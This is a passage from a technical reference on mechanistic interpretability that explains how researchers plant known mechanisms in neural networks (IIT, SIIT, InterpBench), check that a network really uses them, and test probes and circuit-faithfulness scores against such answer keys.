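A more realistic network has to be trained, and the simplest approach is to train it to imitate a program's internal steps as well as its output. Weiss and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to match both the answers and the attention patterns of a program that counts how many different tokens occur equally often. The transformer reached 99.9 per cent accuracy. But matching attention patterns does not ensure that the network's variables have the same effects as the program's.

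Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, train on those effects directly. Their method, interchange intervention training (IIT), performs the same swap in a program and in the network, and adjusts the network until the outputs agree. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

L_IIT = Σ Loss(IntInv(C, b, s, V), IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V))).

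C is the program that describes the chosen mechanism, and N is the network. V is one of the program's variables, and Π(V) is the group of units that the experimenter assigned to hold it. IntInv(C, b, s, V) is the program's output on a base input b when V is set to the value it has on a source input s. The second IntInv is the network's output on b when the units in Π(V) are set to the values they have on s. Loss measures how far apart the two outputs are, and the sum runs over pairs of inputs. Only the network's weights change during training.

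Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes AND, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. It has two hidden units:

- h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂
- h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1, which is correct for all four inputs. In the chosen mechanism, h₁ holds the first input and h₂ holds the second. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), replacing the base's h₁ with the source's should therefore change the output to "true", because both inputs now count as true. But in the network, h₁ becomes 0.45 and h₂ stays at 0.5, so the sum is 0.95 and the output is "false".

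There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two units to swap, which makes 32 possible interventions. The network gives the wrong output for six of them, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25 per cent. After a single training update on one of those failures, it gives the right output for all 32. Its outputs for the four ordinary inputs are the same before and after the update, so testing its behaviour would not have revealed the difference.

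The method isn't limited to transformers. In one of the larger experiments, an image network is given a grid of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determines which of the other three the network should classify: 0 to 3 means the top right, 4 to 6 the bottom left and 7 to 9 the bottom right. The chosen mechanism has a variable for the identity of each digit. An image network with a planted mechanism is more similar to the vision networks that neuroscientists compare with the brain than a text-processing network is.

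### The strictness loss

IIT only swaps the units that the experimenter has assigned to a variable, so it can miss effects from the rest of the network. *INTERPBENCH* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) discusses this problem for a network that should compute 3x + 2. Suppose the network's output is the sum of an assigned unit, h = 3x + 2, and two other units, u = x and v = −x. Since u and v cancel, the output is correct. Swapping h also has the intended effect. With x = 1 as the base and x = 4 as the source, both h and the output become 14. But if we swap only u, the output rises from 5 to 8, although u is supposed to have no role in the mechanism.

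Gupta and colleagues add a term that penalises this and call the result strict interchange intervention training (SIIT). The strictness loss is

L_strict = Σ Loss(y_b, IntInv(N, b, s, U)),

where U is a part of the network that the experimenter has not assigned to any variable and y_b is the correct output for the base input. In the example, this term compares 8 with 5 and pushes the network to stop relying on u. A third term, Σ Loss(y_b, N(b)), measures ordinary errors when nobody intervenes. Each of the three terms has its own weight, and the original algorithm updates the network after computing each one.

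The interchange loss makes the assigned parts behave like the program's variables, the strictness loss stops the other parts from affecting the output, and the behaviour loss keeps the network accurate. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, networks trained without the strictness loss often relied on parts outside the circuit.

The strictness loss has two gaps that matter for testing probes. An unassigned part can still add a constant to the output, because swapping in the same constant from another input doesn't change the output. The part can also carry information that no later layer uses, which the loss neither removes nor adds. SIIT therefore plants only variables that the network uses, and an experimenter would have to add unused ones separately.

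### InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues used SIIT to build InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers. For 85 of them, the mechanism comes from a compiled RASP program. They generated 26 of these programs with GPT-4 and took 59 from TracrBench. The remaining network follows a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers described in a language model. Gupta and colleagues evaluated this network and 16 of the program-based ones, and added the other 69 later.

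The program's steps are assigned to whole attention heads and feed-forward layers. Each feed-forward layer in the compiled network corresponds to the one in the same layer of the new network, and each attention head corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer. The new networks have up to four heads per layer, while the compiled ones usually have one or two, so some heads are left outside the circuit.

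One of the 16 networks again computes the fraction of "x" tokens. The experimenter knows that its first feed-forward layer must supply is_x and that one particular head in the next layer must compute the average. But nobody has specified which direction in the residual stream carries is_x or whether a linear probe can read it, and the direction may differ between two networks trained on the same program.

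For the 16 networks, training used between 20,000 and 120,000 random inputs, in batches of 512, with a learning rate of 0.001. The interchange and behaviour losses had a weight of 1, and the strictness loss had a weight between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. Training continued until, on separate validation inputs, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent and all swaps in unassigned parts left the output unchanged. Training a network usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics processor (GPU).

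The language network performs indirect object identification. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". In the simplified circuit, a duplicate token head finds the earlier position of a repeated token, or outputs −1 if there is none. An S-inhibition head then passes the repeated name to a name mover head, which raises the score of every other name. The network has six layers with four heads each and a 64-dimensional residual stream. Each step of the circuit corresponds to an entire layer, so the known mechanism is located less precisely here than in the RASP programs.

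### The limits of the collection

Many of the 69 later tasks contain little for a probe to find because they apply one function to each number, such as squaring it or checking whether it is prime. Tracr merges consecutive elementwise operations, so a program like this can become a single feed-forward layer with no intermediate variable between input and output. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses the RASP source to label what each component does in 84 InterpBench circuits. It needs only 163 labels, or about two per circuit, which also suggests that the circuits are small. The labels are still a useful addition to the answer key because they state a component's role as well as its location.

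Training can also fail. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to extend InterpBench with 30 more programs. One did not compile within the time limit, and 21 of the trained transformers did not reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, which left eight. If simple mechanisms are easier to train, a collection built this way will contain too many of them, and a method's average score on it may be too optimistic. Training can also take a lot of compute. *MIB* (2025), another benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a network for the indirect-object task that took 70 hours to train on one H100, a much faster GPU than the one Gupta and colleagues used.

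Unlike a compiler, SIIT can produce many implementations of the same mechanism. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) starts from a compiled network and uses SIIT to train new, randomly initialised transformers to implement its mechanism, each with at least as many layers and heads as the original. To get different mechanisms for one task, the procedure first learns several programs for that task. An experimenter can then give an analyst pairs of networks that share a mechanism and pairs that don't, without the tidy weights that would reveal the answer.

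### Several tasks in one network

Networks in ordinary use perform many tasks, but nearly every network described so far performs only one. Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, used SIIT to train several circuits into the same transformer. They designed four tasks by hand. Two concern parentheses (whether they are balanced, and whether there are more left than right ones), and two concern repeated letters. Each input begins with a token that identifies the task, and one attention head is assigned to read it. The circuits have separate attention heads but share feed-forward layers.

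Gupta and colleagues also changed the training. They add up the three losses and update the weights once per batch instead of three times, which works if the optimiser gives less weight to past updates. They also swap each unassigned part with a probability of 50 per cent, instead of swapping one part at a time, so several often change together. They were worried that if two spare heads held the same information, swapping only one might make no difference because the other would make up for it. They used both changes for their 69 later networks.

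Anders and Garriga-Alonso hoped that the shared layers would contain neurons that respond to unrelated things, as many neurons in language models do, but they ran out of time to check. Their design could also help test probes, because a variable that the network uses on inputs for one task can be irrelevant on inputs for another. An experimenter would first have to confirm that the network still computes the variable when it isn't needed.

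*Tracr-Injection* (2025) plants an algorithm in a pretrained language model. It compiles the algorithm with Tracr, then trains the language model's layers to reproduce the compiled network's representations. This setting is more demanding because the planted variables are mixed in with everything else the model has learned. However, the experimenter knows only the injected part, and the model may already have had its own way of doing the task.

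### Training normally on a task with known variables

An experimenter can also leave the inside of the network alone and choose a task whose important variables are easy to calculate. The simplest design uses inputs with several independent features, such as pictures that vary in shape, colour and texture, and gives the network a separate output for each feature. If each output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, its weights are already a successful linear probe for that feature's score. The experimenter therefore knows that the last hidden layer contains the features in linear form, but not how the earlier layers extract them. Leaving out one output makes its feature a candidate for an unused variable, although the network may discard that feature.

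This approach allows different mechanisms for the same function, as small networks for logic gates show. XOR is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. No single weighted sum with a threshold can compute it, so the network needs at least one intermediate step. It can compute "A or B" and "A and B", then answer "true" if only the first holds. It can also check for "A but not B" and "B but not A", then answer "true" if either holds. Both methods give the right answer for all four possible input pairs.

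Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR perfectly. It was small enough for them to list every possible circuit and every group of units that might hold a given variable. They tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions and found perfect implementations of both in the same network, each in several places. Knowing the task, and even knowing that a mechanism passed every intervention, was therefore not enough to identify a unique mechanism.

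This result also matters for networks trained towards a mechanism, because a network that passes the tests for the planted mechanism might also pass them for a different one. The problem may be worse for XOR than for most tasks, since four inputs allow only 16 ordered pairs for each variable. A wrong algorithm is more likely to fail when tested on a larger set of inputs.

### A task that requires keeping track of probabilities

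Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used a task with a richer variable. They trained a transformer to predict the next token in sequences from a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and produces the letters A, B and C. At each step, the process changes state or stays in the same one, and emits a letter. Each state favours a different letter but sometimes emits the others, so an observer who sees only the letters can't be sure which state the process is in.

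The best an observer can do is to keep a probability for each state and update it after every letter. These three probabilities are the belief state. If η is the current belief state, written as a row of three numbers, then after the letter x it becomes

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a process in state i moves to state j and emits x. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, sums the three results, and dividing by this sum makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

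Suppose the process stays in its state with probability 0.8 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.1. It then emits its new state's favourite letter with probability 0.8 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.1. An observer starts with a belief of 1/3 for each state. After an A, the belief state is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). If the second letter is also an A, the belief state becomes about (0.94, 0.03, 0.03), but if it is a B, the belief state becomes about (0.30, 0.62, 0.08).

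The experimenter can do this calculation for every input and so knows the correct belief state at every position. Shai and colleagues used these values as the targets of a linear probe on the transformer's 64-dimensional residual stream. The belief states of Mess3 form a fractal when plotted in a triangle, which makes it easy to see whether a probe has recovered their arrangement. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) treats Mess3 as a family of processes with two settings, one for how clearly the letters reveal the states and one for how the states change, which an experimenter can vary to get many related tasks.

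A network that predicts Mess3 perfectly must have the information in the belief state, because the probabilities of the next letter determine the belief state. In the example, the probability of an A is 1/3 + 0.49(η_A − 1/3), where η_A is the belief in the state that favours A. A probe for the belief state may therefore succeed merely because the network has computed its output. To address this, Shai and colleagues used a second process, which repeatedly produces two random bits followed by their XOR. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next token. If a probe can tell those states apart, the network holds more information than its next-token prediction contains.

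Neither process determines how the network computes the belief state. The formula updates the belief one letter at a time, but a transformer processes all positions in parallel and could combine evidence from many earlier letters at once. It might also build up the belief state over several layers. The experimenter knows the variable's value but not the steps the network takes to compute it or where in the network they happen.

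### Choosing between the three

The table compares the approaches. Its last column refers to the four claims an analyst might make (presence, use, place and shared mechanism).

| Approach | What the experimenter knows | Cost | Realism | Claims it can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the weights (Tracr) | Every variable, the layer that writes it and its exact direction | Writing the program; no training | Low: sparse weights and a separate set of dimensions for each variable | All four |
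| Training towards a mechanism (SIIT) | The used variables and the head or layer assigned to each, but not the direction | Usually 1 to 8 GPU hours, up to 70 for the indirect-object task; some networks fail | Medium: learned weights, but small networks and mostly one task each | Use, place (to the nearest component) and shared mechanism |
| Normal training on a chosen task | The correct value of the required variables for every input | One ordinary training run | High for the training, though the tasks are simple | Presence; the others only after interventions |

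The realism column describes how the networks are made more than what they compute. A RASP program may be closer to what ordinary training produces than the compiled weights suggest. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from small, normally trained transformers. They often recovered simple programs when the transformer also worked on inputs longer than those it was trained on.

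Written weights are the easiest place to start when testing whether probes can separate used from unused variables. The experimenter can add an unused variable by having one layer write it to a dimension that no later layer reads, and can make it exactly as easy to decode as a used one. Repeating the test on networks trained with SIIT can then show whether the result holds for learned weights.

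## Checking that the network uses the planted mechanism

A planted mechanism can serve as an answer key only if the network uses it. Compression can change how a network stores a variable, and a trained network can give the right outputs through a different mechanism. The experimenter therefore tests whether the finished network uses the planted mechanism before an analyst sees any of its activations.

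### Five checks

1. **Behaviour.** The experimenter runs the network on new inputs and compares its outputs with the program's. If they differ, the network doesn't compute the intended function and the other checks are pointless. Agreement is weak evidence, though. The small AND network described earlier was right on every input, yet it failed 6 of its 32 possible swaps.
2. **Interchange interventions on the planned components.** After each swap, the output should be what the program gives when its variable changes in the same way. If the output doesn't move, the component may not carry the variable, or another component may hold a copy that makes up for the swap. If the output moves to an unexpected value, the component probably carries something else as well.
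3. **Interchange interventions on all other components, one at a time.** The output should stay the same. If it changes, a component outside the planned circuit affects the result.
4. **Swaps of several unplanned components at once.** Again the output should not change. A change here, after every single swap has passed, means that the components matter only in combination.
5. **Unfamiliar inputs.** The experimenter repeats the first four checks on inputs unlike those used in training. A network that fails only here has the planted mechanism on the training distribution, and the answer key holds only for inputs of that type.

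The 3x + 2 network from Gupta and colleagues shows why the third check is necessary. It passes the first two because its unplanned units, u = x and v = −x, cancel in ordinary runs and when the experimenter swaps h. Swapping u alone, however, changes the output. If an analyst reported that the network uses the value in u, scoring that report against the answer key would wrongly count it as a false alarm.

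Swapping u and v together would hide the problem because they would cancel again, so joint swaps can't replace single ones. The table adds three made-up variants of the network that also pass the third check. All four networks compute 3x + 2 correctly on their training inputs and respond correctly to a swap of h. The base input is x = 1 and the source is x = 4, except in the last row.

| Units in the network | What reveals the fault |
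|---|---|
| h = 3x + 2, plus u = x and v = −x | Swapping u alone gives 8 instead of 5 |
| h = 3x + 2, plus (u − v)(w − z), where all four units equal x | Swapping u and w together gives 14 instead of 5 |
| h = 3x, plus k = 2 | Setting k to zero gives 3 instead of 5 |
| h = 3x + 2, plus r = max(0, x − 10), trained on x from 0 to 10 | Running the network on x = 12 gives 40 instead of 38 |

The last two rows illustrate two limits that Gupta and colleagues acknowledge in their training method. Unplanned components can add a constant, or they can become active on inputs outside the training distribution. The constant is fairly harmless for a test of probes. It carries no information about the input, and a linear probe has its own constant term, so it can recover 3x + 2 from 3x. Activity on unfamiliar inputs is a more serious problem if the analyst can choose the test inputs.

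### How InterpBench's networks did

Gupta and colleagues compared their method, SIIT, with the original interchange intervention training (IIT) on the 16 main program-based tasks in InterpBench. They used the same set-up for both, except that the strictness loss had a weight of zero for IIT. They then swapped each component and measured its effect as the share of swaps after which the network no longer gave the correct output for the base input. For numerical outputs, a change of 0.05 or more counted as an effect.

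Components outside the circuit often changed the output in the networks trained with IIT, but almost never in the SIIT networks. The median effect of these components was zero in all 16 SIIT networks, and the largest effect of any single one was 9 per cent. In 11 of the 16, swapping any planned component changed the output almost every time. The effects varied more in the other five, and one of these had a planned component with no measurable effect. This could be because the component carries out a step of the program that makes no difference on the test inputs, but an experimenter should remove such a step from the list of used variables.

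The 9 per cent is a little surprising, because training stopped only at a perfect score on the validation inputs. Different tolerances for numerical outputs might explain it, or training may have stopped at a moment when the network happened to do well on those particular inputs. Either way, the final check needs to use inputs that played no part in deciding when to stop. It also needs to cover each network separately, because in shorter training runs the standard deviation of scores across random seeds averaged 7 to 9 percentage points, and was far higher for some tasks than for others.

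Gupta and colleagues also replaced each component's activation with its average, rather than its value on another input, and the unplanned components again had almost no effect. The results were less reassuring when they set activations to zero. In one network, half of the unplanned components changed the output at least 75 per cent of the time when zeroed. In another, zeroing one of the unplanned components affected the output, but zeroing the planned components did not.

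Gupta and colleagues suggest that the circuits may not be entirely true or that zeroing may be unreliable, as many researchers already believe. Constant contributions would also produce this pattern, since replacing an activation with its average preserves a constant contribution, while replacing it with zero removes it. Most of the unplanned components with a large effect under zeroing had activations that hardly varied, which supports this explanation. A few did not fit, and Gupta and colleagues left them unexplained.

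The hardest test removed all unplanned components at once by replacing their activations. Accuracy fell sharply for some networks, especially those with numerical outputs. For the network that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, 28.9 per cent of the outputs were within 0.1 of the right answer and 84.1 per cent within 0.25, which are large errors for a quantity between 0 and 1. These results don't justify calling the planned components sufficient on their own. They don't prove that the circuit is wrong, though, because replacing so many activations puts the remaining components in a state that never occurred in training.

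The evidence is still much better than for circuits that people have found in ordinary models. When Gupta and colleagues measured the same effects in GPT-2 small, a language model, some components outside the published circuit for indirect object identification mattered more than some inside it. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put six circuits through three statistical tests:

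- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random input.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, how well the rest of the model does on an input should be unrelated to how well the full model does on it.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path added to it.

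Two circuits compiled with Tracr passed all three tests. Of the four circuits discovered in trained models, one passed two tests, one passed only minimality, and the circuits for indirect objects and for comparing years passed none. These results support using planted circuits as the standard and suggest that the tests can identify a real circuit. The second conclusion is tentative because there were only two compiled circuits, both very tidy.

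### Whether there is only one mechanism to find

All five checks test whether the planted mechanism fits the network, but not whether another mechanism fits equally well. Méloux and colleagues answered that second question for their XOR network by searching it exhaustively in two ways.

One search started from the network and looked for every circuit that reproduces the network's outputs without error, then for every way of reading each circuit's units as logic gates. It found 85 perfect circuits with 45,543 valid readings between them, or about 536 per circuit. A second search started from candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that could hold each algorithm's variables. It found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. These numbers grew rapidly in larger networks.

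This makes the phrase "the mechanism" questionable. After planting a mechanism and confirming that the network uses it, an experimenter knows one correct description of the network. If an analyst proposes a different description, the experimenter can't reject it just because it isn't the planted one. The fair procedure is to test it with the same interventions and mark it wrong only if it fails.

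Several replies make the problem look smaller. One is that many of the descriptions may be equivalent. In the small network from the start of this reference, "the network computes S and adds x₃" and "the network computes 2S, halves it and adds x₃" differ only in labelling. Descriptions can also differ in how much detail they give. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* points out that a circuit is always a valid description of itself, though a useless one, and that each choice of how much detail to abstract away can give another valid description. On this view, a network will always have many valid descriptions, and the useful question is which of them are equivalent.

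That reply doesn't cover the two ways of computing XOR described earlier, because they use different pairs of variables and no relabelling turns one pair into the other. An experimenter can reduce this kind of ambiguity by choosing a task with many inputs and a mechanism with several variables to swap.

Evidence from larger networks is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the input statistics while keeping the task the same in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The resulting circuits differed in structure but carried out the same function, which suggests that some of the differences between circuits are superficial. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that the different circuits produced by reasonable choices of analysis are not interchangeable. The two results concern different sources of variation, so they may both be right. Together they suggest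 that experimenters should test whether two circuits are interchangeable rather than assume it.

Méloux and colleagues discuss two further responses. Researchers could set stricter criteria for explanations, such as passing several complementary kinds of test. Or they could stop asking for a unique explanation and accept any that lets them predict and control the network. The second is reasonable for engineering but doesn't help much here, because the question is whether probing and RSA reveal how a network computes, and an answer key that accepts every useful description would make the test too easy to pass.

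### Interventions that create the effect they measure

The checks also assume that a successful swap shows how the network normally works. This assumption is fairly safe for swaps of a whole component, because the component's new activations all come from one real input. Swapping along a single direction mixes activations from two inputs, which may create a pattern that no input produces.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can mislead with a network that copies its input to its output. It has three hidden units, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and

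output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + h₃.

The signal passes through h₃. Unit h₁ is disconnected, meaning its value never reaches the output. Unit h₂ is dormant, meaning it could change the output but is always zero. Swapping h₁ or h₂ alone between two inputs therefore does not change the output.

Now suppose the experimenter swaps along the direction in which h₁ and h₂ increase equally. With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, the hidden units start at (1, 0, 1). The sum h₁ + h₂ is 1 for the base and 5 for the source, so the swap raises h₁ and h₂ by 2 each, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, the source's answer. The intervention succeeds completely without changing h₃, because the swap uses the difference in the disconnected unit, h₁, to activate the dormant unit, h₂.

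Feed-forward layers in transformers have many disconnected dimensions. In GPT-2 small, each layer has 3,072 hidden units that feed into a 768-dimensional residual stream, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that carries the order of the two names in the indirect-object task. They searched in a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found unimportant, and in the residual stream at the same depth. They then repeated each swap without the disconnected part of the direction. The middle column below shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. A figure above 100 per cent means that the model preferred the wrong name on average after the swap.

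| What they swapped | Preference removed | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the feed-forward layer loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and swapping the entire layer has no useful effect. The direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward result is an illusion and the residual stream result is real.

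In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They apply the same test to h₃, the unit that carries the signal in the copying network. Part of the h₃ direction is also disconnected, since raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When they remove that part, the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject the right answer.

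This calculation depends on using the shortened direction that remains after part of it is removed, as Wu and colleagues do. Restoring the direction's original length brings the output back to 5 in this network, although they expect it to make the mismatch worse. Restoring the length has the same effect for the misleading direction, because with a single output only one direction can matter. The copying network is thus too small to show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues also note that its labels are somewhat artificial, since rotating the hidden layer makes the misleading direction look like the real one.

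The other objections in the reply are stronger. A swap that changes the model's answer only 4.2 per cent of the time fails by the usual standard, and Wu and colleagues would not have reported it as a discovery. In another experiment, on recalling facts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and did not test it on others. They defend counting partial effects by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, and that a few partial shifts would together change the answer.

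The two groups agree on more than their argument suggests. Wu and colleagues repeated the indirect-object experiment and got about 70 per cent accuracy in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the feed-forward layer. Under either view, if an experimenter uses DAS to find the exact direction of a variable inside a planned component of a planted network, the result needs high accuracy on new inputs, and swapping the whole component should have the same effect.

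### Searches that can find anything

DAS searches only over rotations of the activation space, which are linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without this restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, some mapping will match any network perfectly to any algorithm for the same task.

The main assumptions are that different inputs give different activations, and that the activations can be set to produce any of the possible outputs. A flexible enough mapping can then recover the input from the activations, calculate the algorithm's variables and store them in new coordinates. After a swap, it converts the new values into activations that make the network give the predicted output, so the mapping carries out the algorithm and the network contributes little.

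Sutter and colleagues also found this in practice, reaching over 80 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on small networks with random weights. On randomly initialised language models, they reached 100 per cent for the indirect-object task, which such models can't perform. As training progressed, simpler mappings were enough for a perfect score, so the complexity of the mapping gives some information about the network even when the accuracy is uninformative.

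Restricting the search to linear mappings removes the problem but requires an assumption about how networks store information that may be false. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between restricted and unrestricted searches. An experimenter who plants a mechanism can avoid this choice, because the variables are assigned to components before training. Swapping a whole attention head, for example, requires no search. The choice returns only when the experimenter wants to locate a variable more precisely than the training specified. A useful control is then to run the same search on an untrained network. If the search succeeds there too, its success on the planted network is not evidence that the network uses the mechanism.

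### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

As a shortcut, researchers often summarise the evidence for a circuit in a single faithfulness score. They replace all activations outside the circuit and measure how closely the outputs still match the full model's. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether the better of two circuits gets the higher score.

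They started from the known circuits of ten InterpBench networks and from four published circuits in language models. They made altered versions of the same size by replacing anywhere from one component to 75 per cent of the circuit with other components. For each pair of circuits, they compared the faithfulness scores on one set of inputs with the share of the model's answers that each circuit reproduced on another set. They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score reproduced fewer answers.

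When the replacement activations came from other inputs, the score misranked between 0.7 and 16.3 per cent of the pairs of altered circuits in the InterpBench networks. With zeros, the share reached 70 per cent in two of the ten networks. In one network, the score with zeros ranked an altered version above the known circuit in 72 per cent of comparisons, although those versions reproduced on average 61 percentage points fewer of the model's answers. For circuits that four automated methods found in the language models, the score also misranked between 13.2 and 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, when the activations came from other inputs.

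Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still receive input from outside it, and replacing that input changes what they compute. To test this, they restored some of the original signals to the circuits in 100 misranked pairs. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, and in 60 of those, restoring about 5 per cent of the available groups of connections was enough.

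The results with zeros are the most worrying. Many of the other errors are small. In the InterpBench networks, the median loss with activations from other inputs was about half a percentage point. Some errors may only reflect the difference between the two measures, since a circuit can match the model's probabilities more closely and still get slightly fewer answers right. The 96 reversals don't show that restoring signals makes the score reliable, because Geng and colleagues searched for restorations that would correct the error, trying up to 50 per pair. But the study gives a good reason not to rely on one overall score to confirm a planted circuit. The individual swaps are more informative, and activations from other inputs are safer than zeros.

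### How many interventions a claim needs

Even well-chosen swaps test only a sample of the possible cases. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (November 2026), He, Wu and colleagues worked out which claims about a mechanism a finite number of interventions can establish. Their result depends on a quantity they call the information distance, D*, which measures how much evidence an average intervention provides against the closest mechanism that would make the claim false, if the experimenter chooses the interventions as well as possible.

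If D* is zero, no amount of data can establish the claim. If it is positive, an experimenter who accepts a probability α of wrongly asserting the claim needs on average at least

log(1/α) / D*

interventions, and He and colleagues give a procedure that approaches this minimum as α gets smaller.

The formula applies to the second check. Suppose every tested swap of a planned component succeeds, and the experimenter wants to claim that more than 99 per cent of all such swaps would. The closest mechanism that makes the claim false succeeds 99 per cent of the time, so D* = log(1/0.99), or about 0.01. With α = 0.05, the experimenter needs about 300 successful swaps in a row. Claiming 99.9 per cent takes about 3,000. Random sampling cannot establish that every swap succeeds, because even a mechanism that fails arbitrarily rarely would make the claim false, so D* is zero. The experimenter can establish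 it only by trying every input or by reading it from the weights, which is feasible for small compiled networks.

D* can be zero when only behaviour is measured. He and colleagues built two networks, one with feedback connections and one without, whose outputs are statistically identical at a chosen delay, so no number of input-output tests at that delay can distinguish them. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct network after about 17 trials.

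They also trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones, and all reached 100 per cent accuracy. They then looked for the smallest group of hidden units that carries the answer, which they defined as a group that can be swapped successfully more than 90 per cent of the time. It had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Training on the same task therefore did not produce the same circuit, which is a strong reason to check every planted network individually.

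The number of interventions needed depends on how a claim is worded. An experimenter can show that some set of two attention heads is enough by finding one set that works, but has to rule out every smaller set to show that none of those is enough. In language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues established 220 of 223 claims of the first type, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. Ruling out every individual head in a model took around 1,000 interventions, and ruling out every pair took 100,000 to 300,000.

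The third and fourth checks require more tests because they concern all unplanned components. A network with 24 attention heads has 276 pairs of heads and more than 16 million possible groups. An experimenter can test every head and every pair, but has to sample the larger groups. The experimenter can then record in the answer key that unplanned components rarely matter in the combinations tested, but not that they never matter.

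He and colleagues also show that the usual practice of estimating a success rate from a batch of inputs and comparing it with a threshold can mislead. When the best set of heads fell half a percentage point short of the threshold, tests on 100 inputs led to the false claim that it met the threshold 38 per cent of the time, and tests on 2,000 inputs did so 16 per cent of the time. These errors arise partly because the experimenter tries many sets and reports the one that happened to score best. Fixing the planned components before training avoids that selection.

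### When to trust the answer key

An experimenter can reasonably rely on the answer key if the network meets these conditions:

- It gives the program's outputs on inputs that played no part in training or in deciding when to stop.
- Swaps of each planned component have the predicted effect, in enough trials to support the stated success rate.
- Swaps of the other components leave the output unchanged, singly and in random groups.
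- Replacing unplanned components with their average activations gives the same result. If zeroing them does not, the experimenter has looked for constant contributions.
- The analyst's inputs come from the range on which the network passed.
- Any search for a more exact location succeeds on new inputs and fails on an untrained network.

These conditions don't support every claim equally. The table gives what each of the four claims needs in addition.

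| Claim | What the answer key also needs |
|---|---|
| The variable is present in linear form | The exact direction, as in a compiled network. In a trained network the experimenter would have to fit a linear probe to find out, which makes the test circular |
| The network uses the variable, or doesn't | For each unused variable, a swap of that variable alone that leaves the output unchanged. Swapping its whole component isn't enough if the component also holds a used variable |
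| The variable is at this place | Nothing more for a head or layer. For a direction, a swap along it that works about as well as swapping the whole component |
| Two networks share a mechanism, or don't | For "same", both networks pass the swaps for one mechanism. For "different", each network also fails the swaps for the other's mechanism |

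## Testing linear probes against the planted answer

Suppose an experimenter writes a network whose middle layer holds three independent variables, E, H and U, each equal to +1 or −1. The layer's activations are (3E, H, 2U). The output is the sum of the first two activations, 3E + H, so the network uses E and H but not U.

An analyst who sees only the inputs and activations can decode all three variables without error. The probe weights are (⅓, 0, 0) for E, (0, 1, 0) for H and (0, 0, ½) for U. Interchange interventions give a different result for U. In the table, the base input has E = H = U = 1, and each swap replaces one activation with its value from an input where all three variables are −1.

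| Activation swapped | Activations after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1, 2) | 4 |
| First (E) | (−3, 1, 2) | −2 |
| Second (H) | (3, −1, 2) | 2 |
| Third (U) | (3, 1, −2) | 4 |

As with S and D in the first example network, the probe scores don't distinguish the used variables from the unused one. After adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 to each activation, the best linear probe is right 99.9 per cent of the time for E, 98 per cent for U and 84 per cent for H. Ranking the variables by accuracy would then put the unused U ahead of the used H, only because the network stores U on a larger scale.

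### A used variable that the probe misses

A linear probe can also fail on a variable that the network uses. Suppose a network stores two bits, A and B, as 0 or 1 in separate units. The next layer computes max(0, A − B) and max(0, B − A), and the output is their sum, which equals the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two bits.

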